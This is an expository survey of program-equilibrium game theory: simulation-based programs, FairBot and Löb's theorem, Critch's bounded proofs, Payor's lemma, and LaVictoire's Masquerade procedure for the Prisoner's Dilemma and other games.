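Suppose that in a game with three players, each program runs the other two with probability 1 − e and otherwise cooperates without running them. The expected number of simulations is multiplied by 2(1 − e) at each level, so it grows without limit if e is less than one half. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the programs then halt with probability at most e/(1 − e). If e is 0.05, they run forever about 95% of the time.

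A program can avoid this by picking one of the other players at random and simulating only that one. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting in response punishes everyone, but not in games where a player has to punish one particular defector. If the simulated player defects, the program can't tell whether that player was the original defector or was responding to the third player's defection.

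Cooper and colleagues propose that each program decide at the start how deep its simulations can go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs the other programs and gives them the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so that programs of the same design get a lower count. Since the count falls at each level, the simulations must end. A program of this design can simulate several opponents and respond to a whole history of simulated moves. But it repeats a lot of work, and for small e its expected running time is infinite unless it stores and reuses its results.

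Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's for these programs when they all have access to the same random numbers. The programs can then sustain any payoffs that the players can reach together, as long as every player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. If each program has only its own random numbers, they cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

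In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can punish a defector by hiring a lawyer, but this works only if both do it, in which case all three pirates get 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, depending on a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each of the other programs then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of games. The first pirate averages at least 10.75 gold pieces, or at least 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead. Both averages exceed 10, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to every program that uses the others' code only by running it, except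 programs that might respond to a defection by not halting.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here does not have this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that separate random numbers are enough in any game where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each player's move. Here, your score is 1 point, minus 1 if you cooperate, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. Simulation can therefore sustain any pair of average scores that two players can reach with independent moves, as long as both scores are above 1, including unequal pairs such as 2.4 points for one player and 1.2 for the other.

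In other two-player games, a single simulation may not be enough. Suppose the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, doubling it to $6. The second player then either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). If the first player's program simulates the second player's once and sends the money whenever the simulated player is fair, the second player can gain by being greedy a quarter of the time. The second player then receives the money in 75% of games and averages $3 in those games, or $2.25 overall, compared with $2 for always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have the first program run two independent simulations and send the money only if both are fair. Being greedy a quarter of the time then earns about $1.69 on average, and no other rate of greed earns more than $2.

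Players may also have private information that the others need before they can cooperate. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extend Oesterheld's program to this case, with programs that can commit to disclosing information if the others do the same.

### Players described by numbers

CliqueBot and Oesterheld's program follow explicit rules written by programmers, whereas modern AI models get their behaviour from large sets of numbers adjusted in training. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players defined by such numbers, whose behaviour depends on each other's numbers.

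In their simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ. A player cooperates with probability σ(own θ + γ × other player's θ), where σ converts any number into a probability and σ(0) = 1/2. The "coupling", γ, measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts their θ in the direction that increases their own payoff. The adjustments are a way to search for a good θ, and the game itself is still one-shot.

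Suppose both players start near zero, so that each cooperates about half the time. Todorov and colleagues prove that they will move towards cooperation if γ is above the following threshold, and towards defection if it is below:

(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. If you raise θ enough to cooperate 1 percentage point more often, you lose 0.01 points. The other player then cooperates γ percentage points more often, which gains you 0.02γ points. The change therefore raises your score if γ is greater than one half. Todorov and colleagues tested the formula on four games, using 100 values of γ and 20 random starting points for each value. The players switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted threshold.

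Moving towards cooperation does not guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium. In the experiments, θ had to stay between −5 and 5. If both players choose 5, they almost always cooperate. But if γ is 0.7, you can gain by lowering your θ to −5. You then cooperate only 18% of the time, while the other player still cooperates 82% of the time, and your average score rises from 2 to about 2.45 with the payoffs used here. Todorov and colleagues found that neither player could gain by moving θ away from 5 when γ was 1.5 and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

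Cooperation is also easier in the model than in a program game, because γ is part of the rules. A player can choose a low θ but cannot submit anything like DefectBot, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the opponent.

In another experiment, the players used small neural networks and also learned how strongly to respond to each number. They reached cooperative outcomes when they started by responding 1.5 times as strongly to the other player's number as to their own. When they started with no direct response to either number, they did not reliably learn to cooperate, although the networks could represent a cooperative rule.

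## Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program that can read its opponent's code can try to prove what the opponent will do, instead of comparing the code with its own or running it. Two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in an endless loop, but a proof can establish facts about a program without running it. *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that proofs are much more efficient than simulations because two players can each write an argument about the other without starting such a loop.

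### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. In pseudocode:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = cooperate":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

Here "opponent(FairBot)" is the move the opponent makes when it receives FairBot's code. FairBot refers to its own code with the same trick as CliqueBot. PA is the formal system in which FairBot looks for proofs.

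A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof mechanically, line by line. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers.

Programs and proofs are texts, and you can encode any text as a number, so statements of arithmetic can also describe programs and proofs. For any statement P, "PA proves P" becomes the claim that some number encodes a valid proof of P. Logicians write this claim as □P. (This box has nothing to do with the symbol □→ in Yudkowsky's formula.) An ordinary arrow means "if … then". Three facts about □ are enough for everything that follows:

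- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because checking a proof is a calculation and PA can prove the results of calculations.
- If "P → Q" and P are both provable, so is Q. In symbols, □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. In symbols, □P → □□P.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. This result is called Löb's theorem. You might expect PA to prove □P → P for every statement P, since it only means that if P is provable, it is true, but PA does so only for the statements it can prove.

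If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even this claim about its own reliability.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "□L → P" is provable, because that is what L means.
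2. If L is provable, □L is provable too.
3. P follows from those two statements, so P is provable. This gives □L → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P, so □L → P.
5. But "□L → P" is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
6. PA therefore also proves □L, and together with step 4 this gives P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is programmed to cooperate with its copy if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the two copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this.

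Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that both players are the same program, and give a longer proof for two FairBots that different people might have written. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of these lines:

| Line | In words |
|---|---|
| 1. (□A → B) and (□B → A) | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. This follows from reading their code. |
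| 2. (□A and □B) → (A and B) | If there is a proof for each program that it cooperates, both cooperate. |
| 3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof that both cooperate also gives a proof for each one separately. |
| 4. □(A and B) → (A and B) | If it is provable that both cooperate, both cooperate. |
| 5. A and B | Both cooperate, by Löb's theorem. |

Since PA proves that both programs cooperate, each program can find a proof that the other does, and each returns "cooperate".

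Mutual defection looks just as consistent. If neither program found a proof, both would defect, which would explain why there was no proof.

FairBot's rule still leads to cooperation, because FairBot acts on finding a proof. A proof that both programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate, making its conclusion true. FairBot never looks for a proof that they defect, so such a proof would not cause them to defect. FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails.

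You can check this by swapping the two moves. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other, because all five lines still hold if you replace "cooperates" with "defects". They do so even though cooperating by default makes them seem more trusting than FairBot.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only if your program does, so the most you can get against it is 2 points, which you get by submitting FairBot yourself. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with programs quite different from itself, such as CooperateBot.

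### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. An opponent can't get FairBot to cooperate by having code that merely looks trustworthy, or by cooperating with every program except FairBot.

Even a program that always plays the opposite of FairBot's move can't exploit FairBot. Suppose FairBot searches only proofs up to some fixed length, so that it always finishes, and the opponent runs FairBot and then plays the other move. If FairBot found a proof that this opponent cooperates, FairBot would cooperate and the opponent would defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system proves only true statements, so FairBot finds no such proof and defects. The opponent then cooperates,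 and FairBot gets 3 points.

The guarantee fails if the formal system is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and FairBot would then cooperate with everybody, including DefectBot. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, which limits what it can prove about FairBot.

For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot will defect, you have to rule out such a proof, which requires assuming that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore use a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot's own moves don't change, but other programs need PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

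### Programs written in different ways

The five-line proof uses the two programs' code only in line 1. The programs can therefore have different variable names or be written in different languages, as long as PA can prove that each follows FairBot's rule. This means FairBot passes the third test, which CliqueBot fails.

The two programs can use different formal systems, according to Barasz and colleagues, if both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and the common system obeys Löb's theorem and can prove the five lines. A FairBot that uses PA can therefore cooperate with one that uses PA+1, since PA+1 proves everything that PA proves.

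This works even if the two systems contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 and one that uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent will still cooperate with each other. But the second system is unsound if PA is consistent, so a FairBot that uses it can be exploited. It can prove that an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent will cooperate, so it cooperates while the opponent defects.

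Cooper and colleagues point out that, in practice, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If FairBot can't prove that such an opponent will cooperate, it defects. It remains safe, but it gets 1 point instead of 2 against a network that would have cooperated if FairBot had.

### Searching only some of the proofs

No computer can run FairBot as defined so far, because if no proof exists, the program would have to search through infinitely many candidates before defecting. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give their programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof. They defend this simplification on the grounds that Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length.

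FairBot will always return a move if it searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects when none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch (2016) studied two such programs playing each other and found that most people expect them to defect. To prove that its opponent cooperates, each FairBot seems to need a proof that the opponent has found a proof, and that second proof would have to be about yet another. If every proof has to be longer than the one it describes, the programs will reach the k-character limit before the chain ends.

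Two FairBots that search for proofs of up to k characters cooperate if k is large enough. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which he calls Parametric Bounded Löb. It concerns a statement P(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a formal system proves, for every sufficiently large k, that P(k) is true if P(k) has a proof within a length limit that depends on k. Then the system proves P(k) for every k above some threshold, provided the limit grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k.

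The number of digits in k matters because one general argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular FairBot mainly means writing in the value of k, and the number of digits grows slowly as k increases. Suppose, for example, that the general argument takes 1,000,000 characters and each digit of k adds 1,000.

| FairBot's limit k | Length of the proof it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
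| 500,000 | 1,006,000 | Both defect |
| 2,000,000 | 1,007,000 | Both cooperate |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,013,000 | Both cooperate |

The proof each program finds can therefore be far shorter than the program's limit. It shows that the other program will find a proof, but it doesn't have to describe that program's search step by step.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ in both their code and their limits. His theorem makes two main assumptions:

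- Each program cooperates if there is a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit is k + G(length of the opponent's code), where each program has its own value of k, and G is a function that increases with the length of the code.
- G grows fast enough. A long program takes many characters just to write down, and a proof that another proof exists needs additional space. If that additional space is never more than a fixed multiple of the length of the code, letting G be the square of the length is enough.

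The theorem then guarantees that there is a number r such that any two programs of this type cooperate if both values of k are greater than r. The programs don't have to resemble each other in any other way, and their programmers don't have to agree on a value of k. If one program's limit is too small, it defects, and a FairBot playing against it finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so both get 1 point.

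CooperateBot also satisfies the first assumption, which requires a program to cooperate if there is a proof but allows it to cooperate without one. So the theorem guarantees cooperation but not safety. FairBot is safe because it cooperates only when it has found a proof.

The theorem shows that a proof exists within the limit, but that doesn't make the proof easy to find. Even with only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰¹ different texts 1,000 symbols long, so no computer could check them all. A faster search might skip proofs that look unpromising, but it might then miss a proof within the limit, and the theorem applies only to programs that respond to every such proof.

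A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that a practical proof search should always stop and never report a proof of something false. Ideally, it would also detect when a statement refers to the search itself, since that is when Löb's theorem helps. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote software that takes two programs described in the language of provability and efficiently calculates their moves without searching through proofs, but somebody first has to translate the code into that language.

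### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but the theorem's proof depends on the odd sentence L, which is hard to relate to anything a player might think. James Payor found a lemma whose proof doesn't use L. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies it to groups of players.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it will. Suppose every member follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that the group is trustworthy". Everyone then cooperates if the group's trustworthiness is provable (□(□x → x) → x). According to Payor's lemma, if this implication is provable, so is x.

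| Step | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If x is true, "if □x, then x" is true as well. |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | If the group's cooperation is provable, so is its trustworthiness. | Step 1 is provable, so a proof of x leads to a proof of □x → x. |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | If the group's trustworthiness is provable, it cooperates. | This is the members' rule. |
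| 4. □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Combine steps 2 and 3. |
| 5. □(□x → x) | The group's trustworthiness is provable. | Step 4 has just proved it. |
| 6. x | The group cooperates. | Combine steps 3 and 5. |

The argument needs only the first two of the three facts about □. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* counts about 6 lines for the proof of cooperation, compared with about 18 if you prove Löb's theorem first. Members could instead follow FairBot's rule and cooperate if they can prove that all the others will. They would still all cooperate, but the proof would be longer, because it would have to cover what each member can prove about what the others can prove.

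*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) adapts Payor's condition to a program that might face any opponent. This program, called "Payorian FairBot", cooperates exactly when it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". In other words, it cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will not betray it, where betrayal means defecting even though there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates.

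Suppose Ann and Ben both play this way and can read each other's rule. Ben can reason as follows:

1. To betray Ann, a player has to defect against her.
2. If there is a proof that Ann's opponent cooperates, there is therefore also a proof that the opponent doesn't betray her, so she cooperates.
3. This means that Ann never defects against someone who provably cooperates. She never betrays anyone.
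4. Ann will not betray Ben, so Ben cooperates.

Ann can reason the same way about Ben. With the original FairBot, each player could worry that the other will defect because of a similar worry, and only Löb's theorem rules this out. Here each player's rule directly gives the other a reason to cooperate.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures the difference by how many layers of imagined situations a player has to consider. If Ann defects, she must be unable to rule out a situation in which she provably cooperates and Ben defects. In that situation, Ben must be unable to rule out a second in which he provably cooperates and Ann defects. But Ann's cooperation is provable in the first situation, so she can't defect in the second. Reaching this contradiction takes two layers, compared with four for the original FairBot using the same method.

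Payor's condition gives a simpler proof but not a new kind of player. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that the condition is equivalent to both Slepnev's and the one Barasz and colleagues use. Proving that the original condition implies Payor's requires Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) offers five related ways to get cooperation, though according to a later edit, they may be closer to using Löb's theorem than they first appeared. All five allow proofs of any length, so they face the same practical problem as the unlimited FairBot.

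Some safe programs that cooperate with their copies aren't equivalent to FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the example of a program that cooperates if it can prove that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the program cooperates only when such a proof exists and the opponent therefore cooperates, so nobody can exploit this program either.

Payor's lemma may matter more for players who are uncertain. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that a proof of x would be reliable only if it can prove x. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) points out that nothing like this holds for probabilities. A player can be confident that its estimate of its opponent's behaviour is accurate and still think the opponent will probably defect. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post doesn't arrive at a decision procedure that uses it.

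### FairBot against CooperateBot

FairBot also passes the first test. Suppose a matching predictor runs FairBot and copies its move. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the predictor does, and the predictor cooperates if FairBot does. If P is the statement "FairBot cooperates with the predictor", PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. FairBot searches for a proof instead of running the predictor's code, so the predictor doesn't loop forever. The table's entries are for a FairBot whose limit is large enough to find the proofs it needs.

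| Opponent | Can FairBot prove that it cooperates? | FairBot's points | Intended agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictor | Yes, by Löb's theorem | 2 | 2 |
| Exact copy | Yes, by Löb's theorem | 2 | 2 |
| Equivalent with different code | Yes, by Löb's theorem | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | No | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | Yes, directly from its code | 2 | 3 |

FairBot fails only the fifth test. CooperateBot's code returns "cooperate" whatever it receives, so there is a very short proof that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting.

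Payor's condition also leads FairBot to cooperate with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot's cooperation doesn't depend on FairBot's. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second part is true. CooperateBot always cooperates, so "if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, CooperateBot cooperates" is true and easy to prove. Neither version of FairBot checks what its opponent would do if FairBot defected.

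## Turning the special programs into a general decision procedure

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates because its designer had already decided to aim for mutual cooperation. Its code is useless in a game with different moves. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* makes this criticism of the whole line of research, whose strongest results so far describe agents built for particular games. A decision theory such as TDT should determine from a payoff table and the opponent's code whether cooperating is worthwhile.

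In 2012 Patrick LaVictoire, later one of Barasz's co-authors, tried to write a general decision procedure. He wanted it to defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot, and to cooperate with FairBot and with itself, without special instructions for particular opponents. The agent also couldn't check whether it was facing a copy, because another program might behave identically without either being able to prove it. If the agent finds nothing better, it plays its move in a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.

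### Imitating the best constant player

LaVictoire began with the simplest programs, which make the same move against every opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are CooperateBot and DefectBot. The agent works out how its opponent would respond to each, calculates how many points each would score, and copies the move of the one that would score more.

In Newcomb's problem, a program that always takes only box B gets $1 million, because the predictor can easily tell what it will do, while a program that always takes both boxes gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes only box B. A good enough predictor can work this out too, so the box contains the $1 million.

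This method avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals. The agent considers how the opponent would play against a different program, and that game could really take place, so the agent never has to suppose that its own program returns a move that it doesn't return.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method gives these results:

| Opponent | Points for CooperateBot | Points for DefectBot | Agent's move |
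|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictor | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Copy of the agent | 0 | 1 | Defect |

The last row follows from the two above it. The agent defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so its copy does too. The agent finds that CooperateBot would get 0 points against the copy and DefectBot would get 1, so it defects. The copy does the same, and they get 1 point each.

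The agent can also be exploited, because it never checks how the opponent will respond to the agent itself. Suppose an opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else. CooperateBot would get 2 points against it and DefectBot would get 1, so the agent cooperates and gets 0. A weak predictor can cause the same failure without being designed to exploit the agent. It might be able to predict the two constant players but not the agent, which is more complicated. The agent then takes only box B and finds it empty.

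### Checking the opponent's real response

LaVictoire next added what he called a "sanity check". Once the agent has found the more successful constant player, it tries to prove that the opponent's response to the agent itself will earn the agent at least as many points as that player got. If it finds a proof, it makes that player's move. Otherwise it defects.

The check stops the agent from being exploited. The agent cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it, so it never gets 0 as long as its proofs are sound. Against the weak predictor, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. It still takes only box B if it can prove that the predictor can work out its choice.

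The check makes no difference when the agent plays its copy. By the time the agent runs the check, it has already valued cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1. To cooperate with its copy, the agent has to consider a program that does better against the copy than both the program that always cooperates and the one that always defects.

### Four maps from the opponent's move to your own

A matching predictor is one such program. It works out the opponent's move and then makes the same one. LaVictoire's third attempt considers every program of this type. Each program uses a map that assigns one of your moves to each of the opponent's moves. If you have n moves and the opponent has m, there are nᵐ maps, so there are four in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

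The agent works out how a program using each map would do against the opponent, picks the best one, and runs the check before it moves. Against an opponent that follows the same procedure, the maps do as follows:

| Map | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects | What the opponent does | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defects | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defects | 1 |
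| Match | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperates | 2 |
| Reverse | Defect | Cooperate | Defects | 0 |

The opponent also picks the move that gets it the most points. Against a program that always cooperates, it defects and gets 3 points. Against one that always defects, it defects and gets 1. Against one that matches its move, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Against one that plays the opposite of its move, it gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it defects.

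The agent therefore picks the matching map, which cooperates if the opponent does. It still has to prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and the opponent has to prove the same about the agent. Let A be the statement "the agent cooperates" and B the statement "the opponent cooperates". Each cooperates if it finds its proof, so □B → A and □A → B. The proof for two FairBots starts from the same statements, so Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

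One reader thought this argument had a gap. If the agent finds a proof of B, it cooperates, which makes A true, but the opponent needs a proof of A, and a true statement may not be provable. However, if B is provable, then it is also provable that B is provable. The agent's code makes it cooperate when B is provable, so A can be proved as well. The opponent then cooperates, which makes B true. This gives □B → B, as Löb's theorem requires.

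The procedure also avoids the regress in which each player's condition refers to the other's. An opponent can respond to the four maps in 16 ways, and there are 65,536 rules for choosing a move based on those responses, as many as at the top level of Howard's scheme. The agent doesn't need to go through these rules because it only compares the points four simple programs would get.

### When to stop looking for a proof

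Vladimir Nesov contributed a footnote about a practical difficulty with the check. No program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. An agent may therefore give up after a long search even though a proof exists. It then defects, and the argument for mutual cooperation fails.

Nesov listed three ways to deal with this:

- Give the agent an oracle, as LaVictoire and colleagues later did with their programs. The agent is then no longer an ordinary program, because no computer can do what the oracle does.
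- Work out how long the shortest proof could be, and make the agent search at least that far. Critch later proved that this works for two FairBots with large enough limits.
- Never give up. The agent will then find any proof there is, but if there is none, it will never move. This happens against an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else. "Always cooperate" looks like the best map, but the agent can't prove that this opponent will cooperate with the agent itself.

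### Maps as offers

LaVictoire reads each map as a deal the agent could offer. Under the matching map, the agent offers to cooperate if it can work out that the opponent will cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The agent finds out which deals the opponent would accept and picks the best one for itself. The check then confirms that the opponent has accepted, and the agent carries out its side of the deal. The players don't exchange messages or sign anything, because each can predict what the other would say.

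Yudkowsky had described TDT as cooperating if and only if its opponent would take one box in a Newcomb's problem where the TDT agent is the predictor. LaVictoire says his procedure does exactly this. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating with the matching map, and taking two boxes corresponds to defecting against it. An opponent that cooperates with a matching predictor will therefore accept the deal.

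The rule needs an exception for CooperateBot, which would also take one box, whoever the predictor is. LaVictoire's agent defects against CooperateBot because the map "always defect" earns 3 points and the matching map only 2. The rule holds for opponents whose reason for taking one box is that the predictor would have foreseen them taking two.

One reader objected that the result is less new than it looks, because the real players are the programmers, and submitting a program that others can read is a binding commitment. Game theorists have long known that binding commitments can resolve most dilemmas. The reader also doubted that a real agent could be certain what code another will run. Another reader added that two agents with each other's code could run it and talk to the copy, which is far more communication than usual.

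LaVictoire accepted the point about communication but thought the exchange of code could still matter where ordinary communication fails. His example, borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson, is a group of settlers spreading through space, each of whom could start using up resources they all share. Light travels too slowly for anyone to see a distant settler doing this in time to stop it. The settlers could still cooperate if they knew in advance how the others would decide.

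### What the agents cannot prove

LaVictoire later added a warning that his main result was flawed, and at first he thought the flaw was fatal. We can fill in the table of four maps by thinking about what each player would do, but the agents have to prove every entry they rely on, and some of those proofs don't exist.

Suppose the agent plays FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the agent will. Short proofs show that the maps "always cooperate" and "match" each earn 2 points against FairBot. But the agent picks the map with the highest payoff, so FairBot also has to prove that no map earns 3. A map could earn 3 only if FairBot cooperated with a program that defects, which would mean that FairBot's formal system had proved something false. FairBot can't rule this out, because it would have to do so in the same system, which cannot prove its own consistency. FairBot therefore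 finds no proof that the agent will cooperate, and it defects.

The difficulty is clearest for a program that uses the reverse map, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot, neither program should find a proof that the other cooperates, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates and gets 0. But proving that both searches fail requires a stronger system than either program uses.

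LaVictoire tried using a weaker system to compare the maps and a stronger one for everything else. The resulting agent cooperates with FairBot but not with a copy of itself. Cooperating with the copy requires a proof in the weaker system that the copy cooperates with FairBot, and no such proof exists.

He then announced that the approach had failed. A short time later he found a repair.

### The repaired procedure

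LaVictoire called the repaired procedure Masquerade because it tries out simple programs, or masks, and then acts as the one that does best. The first of his two changes was to leave out masks that cause problems, such as the reverse map. DefectBot and FairBot are enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second was to rewrite FairBot so that other programs can more easily prove what it does. The new FairBot works through a sequence of formal systems that starts with PA. Each later system (PA+1, PA+2 and so on) adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. In each system, FairBot first looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects. As soon as it finds either, it makes the same move as its opponent. If it reaches the end of the sequence without finding one, it defects.

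The order in which the programs search for proofs matters because two of them could end up either cooperating or defecting together. If both searched for proofs of defection first, they would defect against each other.

Masquerade follows these steps:

1. Look for proofs of what would happen if DefectBot played the opponent, and if FairBot did, starting in PA and moving up the ladder.
2. Pick the mask that gets more points. If it gets no more than 1, defect.
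3. Look for a proof that the opponent responds to Masquerade with the same move it makes against that mask.
4. If there is a proof, make the mask's move. Otherwise defect.

Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask gets 3 points and the FairBot mask gets 2. CooperateBot also cooperates with Masquerade itself, so Masquerade defects and gets 3. Against another Masquerade, the DefectBot mask gets 1 and the FairBot mask gets 2, so both agents choose the FairBot mask. Löb's theorem again ensures that both checks succeed.

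Each result needs a slightly stronger system than the results it depends on:

| Players | Result | System that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and its copy | Both cooperate | PA |
| FairBot and DefectBot | Both defect | PA+1 |
| Masquerade and DefectBot | Both defect | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot | Both cooperate | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and its copy | Both cooperate | PA+4 |

A ladder with a few more levels than this is therefore high enough, and the agents don't have to keep adopting stronger systems to outdo each other.

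Readers found one more gap, in the proof that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate. The new FairBot acts on the first proof it finds. A proof in PA+3 that Masquerade cooperates is therefore useless if FairBot has already found a proof of defection lower down, and PA+3 has to rule that out. Benja Fallenstein, another of Barasz's co-authors, supplied the missing argument, which PA+3 can prove:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, but FairBot defects because a weaker system proves that Masquerade defects.
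2. PA+3 proves everything the weaker system does, so it proves two contradictory statements and is inconsistent.
3. PA+3 has an axiom that the weaker systems are consistent, which is enough to conclude that Masquerade really does defect.
4. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 had proved that FairBot cooperates, so PA+3 doesn't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 is consistent, which contradicts step 2.

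The repaired proof covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire planned to extend it to other games by including every constant move as a mask, along with every deal that both players prefer to a Nash equilibrium. He didn't know whether two Masquerades would cooperate if they used different formal systems, as two FairBots can.

Barasz and colleagues later built a general framework for programs that base their moves on what they can prove about each other. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of these programs to any game. A program must then know which player it is, since the players may have different moves available, and it must have several logical formulas to choose among more than two moves. Someone still has to choose the formulas for each program.

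### When two agents want different deals

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that have to pick a definite move both prefer the same deal. Other games offer several. Suppose two players can each work on plan A, work on plan B, or defect. A plan succeeds only if both players work on it. Plan A is better for the first player and plan B for the second:

| | Second player: plan A | Second player: plan B | Second player: defect |
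|---|---|---|---|
| First player: plan A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| First player: plan B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player: defect | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates both plans, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 point each, even though both agents would do better under either plan.

Each player now has 27 maps. The first player's best map is "plan A if you choose plan A, otherwise defect". Against a simple program that used this map, the second player would choose plan A and get 2 points instead of 1, and the first player would get 3. No map could get the first player 4, because the second player would then get 0, and can always get at least 1 by defecting. By the same reasoning, the second player's best map is "plan B if you choose plan B, otherwise defect".

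When two of LaVictoire's agents play this game, the first tries to prove that the second will choose plan A, and the second tries to prove that the first will choose plan B. Neither finds a proof, so they get 1 point each. Each would have accepted the other's deal if a simpler program had offered only that deal.

If an agent tries its favourite deal first and accepts the other one when necessary, an opponent that can read this in the agent's code has no reason to accept the first offer.

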